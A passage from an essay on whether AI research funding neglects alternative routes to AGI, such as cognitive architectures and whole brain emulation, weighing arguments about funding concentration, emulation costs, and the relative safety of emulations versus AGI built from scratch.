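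World models are therefore a poor example of a route that nobody will fund. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and logical systems such as NARS are better examples, since none of these companies is building them. But those projects have also produced less for the work already put into them, which should lower most people's estimate of a.

### Does the money simply follow results?

One reply to the critics is that language models attract money because they work. The timing supports this, since papers about them multiplied after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The models have since improved at mathematics, programming and unfamiliar games, and funders would be wrong to ignore those results.

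Success shows that the money spent so far achieved a great deal, which is a reason to raise a. It doesn't show what the next billion will achieve, and a very successful route can still receive too much funding. Results also depend on funding, so a method that gets thousands of researchers and the largest computers will probably look better than one that gets neither, even if the two started with equal promise.

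*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a new approach would struggle to catch up because engineers have learned skills suited to the current one and investors have committed capital to it. As long as the current approach keeps improving, alternatives look riskier and take longer to pay off. The incentive would change if another approach looked likely to provide similar abilities at lower cost, which is roughly what Flourish is offering investors.

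This can happen even when everyone acts rationally. Klinger and colleagues cite a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which researchers have strong incentives to work on the dominant technology, even though society would benefit if some of them kept working on an alternative. Whoever does that work makes the sacrifice alone, but everyone benefits from it if the dominant technology fails. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes a similar pattern among AGI projects. Alternatives did well when they matched a commercial opportunity, and larger rivals could absorb or copy the rest. Commercial pressure also drew attention away from abilities that were slow to develop or hard to sell.

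This is the best argument that some routes are underfunded, because it gives a reason why the market would divide funding badly. It applies most strongly to research with no foreseeable product. It is also a reason for governments and charities to fund such work, since companies would give up profits by doing so.

A second reply is that large companies explore several routes. Google DeepMind works on language models, video-generating world models, reinforcement learning and evolutionary search, and Meta has continued with JEPA. Klinger and colleagues found that organisations that published more papers covered a wider range of topics, which gives this reply some support. But when they compared equal-sized samples of papers, those with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Companies concentrated on deep learning and the computing equipment it needs, and did less work on symbolic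 and evolutionary methods.

Relying on universities may not broaden AI research. Klinger and colleagues found that MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon had some of the narrowest research, along with Google and Microsoft, after adjusting for how much each organisation published and whether it was a company. The margins of error were wide, and the papers dated from 2018 to 2020. Still, a funder who wants unusual research might do better to fund a less famous university.

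The harm from being wrong also depends on timing. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) warns that if scaling reaches its limits, further progress may need methods very different from today's. Research on an alternative can take decades to become useful, as it did with neural networks, so there could be a long delay if everyone waits for language models to stall before starting that research.

### Emulation as a hedge

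Supporters of brain emulation can also complain that their own route is neglected. Randal Koene makes the case for it at Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes whole brain emulation. His *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024) starts from a forecast by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

Aschenbrenner expected the effective computing power behind AI models to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude during the 2020s through higher spending, better chips and better algorithms. In the best years of Moore's law, computing power grew by one to one and a half orders of magnitude per decade. He thought growth would slow sharply after the early 2030s, because by then a single computing cluster might cost $100 billion to $1 trillion, close to the most anyone could afford, and designers would already have made the easy gains from specialised chips. He therefore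 thought AGI would probably either arrive soon or take much longer.

Koene considers what would follow if AGI doesn't arrive soon. A system that runs on a trillion-dollar cluster and still falls short of AGI would be worse value than hiring people. Progress would then need new ideas, which he thinks may have to come from studying the brain. He favours emulating the whole brain because its regions use different algorithms that work together, and studying one region at a time could miss how they interact. A detailed emulation would also let researchers follow a single thought through the circuits that produce it.

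Byrnes's reasoning makes this a better argument for studying the brain than for emulating it, because understanding the brain might be enough to build AGI. Timing is also a problem for Koene's hedge. Language models were still improving quickly in late 2026, and the hedge would be most valuable in the 2030s, when Schons expects a mouse emulation at best.

Emulation is cheap by the standards of the AI industry. Schons optimistically estimates that a convincing mouse emulation would cost about $1 billion and the first human one tens of billions, though he says the cost could easily be ten times higher. Even at ten times the estimate, the human project would cost roughly what the largest technology companies spend on equipment and buildings in a year or two. Spending that much might bring emulation much sooner, but growing neurons and scanning tissue would still take time.

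### What $100 million would buy

The author who priced a human emulation at $20,000 to $80,000 an hour doubts that investing in emulation before AGI is worthwhile. By a very simple calculation, a $100 million investment would lower existential risk by about 3 in a million, or 0.3 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) per billion dollars. Most of that benefit comes from a narrow scenario in which emulations make AI much safer and a worldwide moratorium on AI gives researchers time to finish them.

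If the catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, even a reduction of 3 in a million in its probability would save 24,000 lives on average, at about $4,200 each, a cost that compares well with that of many charities. The case against investing presumably depends on there being better ways to reduce the same risk, and on how far to trust such a rough estimate.

The calculation also measures safety, whereas Koene's hedge is about reaching AGI at all. So someone could accept the estimate and still think emulation is neglected as a route to AGI, or reject the hedge and still want emulations for safety.

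### The argument that emulation research is harmful

Some people who fear that AGI would kill everyone think that more money for emulation would make matters worse. They accept that a faithful emulation of a decent person might be safe, and even very helpful, but they object to the years of research that would come before it.

Like Byrnes, they expect researchers to learn how the brain produces intelligence before anyone can copy all of it, and they think AI companies will use whatever findings they can. A project that gets between 5% and 95% of the way would therefore speed up dangerous AI without producing the emulation that was supposed to help. Secrecy might prevent this, but a project that large would be hard to keep secret for decades.

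Suppose full success has a value of +10, a project that stalls partway has a value of −1, and one that achieves nothing has a value of 0. If success has a 5% chance, stalling 60% and achieving nothing 35%, the expected value is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. If the chance of success is instead 10% and the chance of stalling 55%, the expected value is 1 − 0.55 = +0.45. These numbers are invented too, but they show that a small disagreement about the chance of success can reverse the conclusion.

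The same critics say machine learning makes the problem worse. When researchers can't measure something in a brain, they can train that part of the model until the whole model performs well. This makes success more likely, but the result is a less faithful copy. It might behave like a person for half a minute and then gradually become something else, because it learns differently. The main reason to trust an emulation is that it shares a human's values, and each trained part weakens that reason.

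The critics accept that mapping a brain's connections may be fairly safe if nobody tries to work out its learning algorithms, which is close to Byrnes's view. They also accept that an emulation project would reveal little new if a company like Flourish had already found those algorithms.

These critics' weakest premise is that partial results would help AI companies a lot. Recent progress in AI has drawn little on neuroscience. If that continues, partial emulations will be mostly harmless, but Koene's hope that they will provide new ideas will also look doubtful. If neuroscience starts to contribute a lot, a funder whose only aim is to reach AGI will have a good reason to support the research that the critics want to stop.

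### Eth's comparison of safety

Eth compared the safety of AGI written from scratch, AGI based loosely on the brain, and whole brain emulation. He agreed with the philosopher Nick Bostrom that AGI based loosely on the brain would be the most dangerous. It would inherit the brain's messiness, which would make its goals hard to control, but not compassion or other human values. Safety would follow a J-shaped curve, falling at first as AGI became more similar to the brain, then rising steeply near a full copy.

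Language models are hard to place on this curve. Eth asked how a programmer could ever specify fairness or happiness. These models learn a great deal about both from human writing, although their structure is based only loosely on the brain. A machine can therefore learn what people value without closely resembling a brain, though this knowledge doesn't guarantee that it will act on those values.

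Bostrom and Eth disagree about whether brain emulations or AGI written from scratch should come first. Bostrom leans towards AGI written from scratch. He expects it to eventually become more powerful than emulations, so people will have to survive its arrival either way, and building emulations first would add a second dangerous transition. Eth replies that emulations of intelligent and ethical people could make the later transition much safer.

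Suppose that AGI written from scratch carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if ordinary people build it. If emulations carry a 5% risk of their own but halve the later risk to 10%, the combined risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.9, or 14.5%, so building emulations first is safer, as Eth argues. If they reduce the later risk only to 18%, the combined risk is about 22%, and building them first is more dangerous, as Bostrom argues. The two orders are equally safe when emulations cut the later risk to just under 16%.

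Eth expected a large reduction for two main reasons. First, he thought people would choose to copy someone unusually ethical, although he admitted that employers in a competitive economy might choose the most profitable workers instead. Second, he cited Hanson's estimate that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times faster than people, which would let a small team do centuries of safety research in a few months. At the more recent estimate of five times human speed, the same team would do only a year or two of research in that time.
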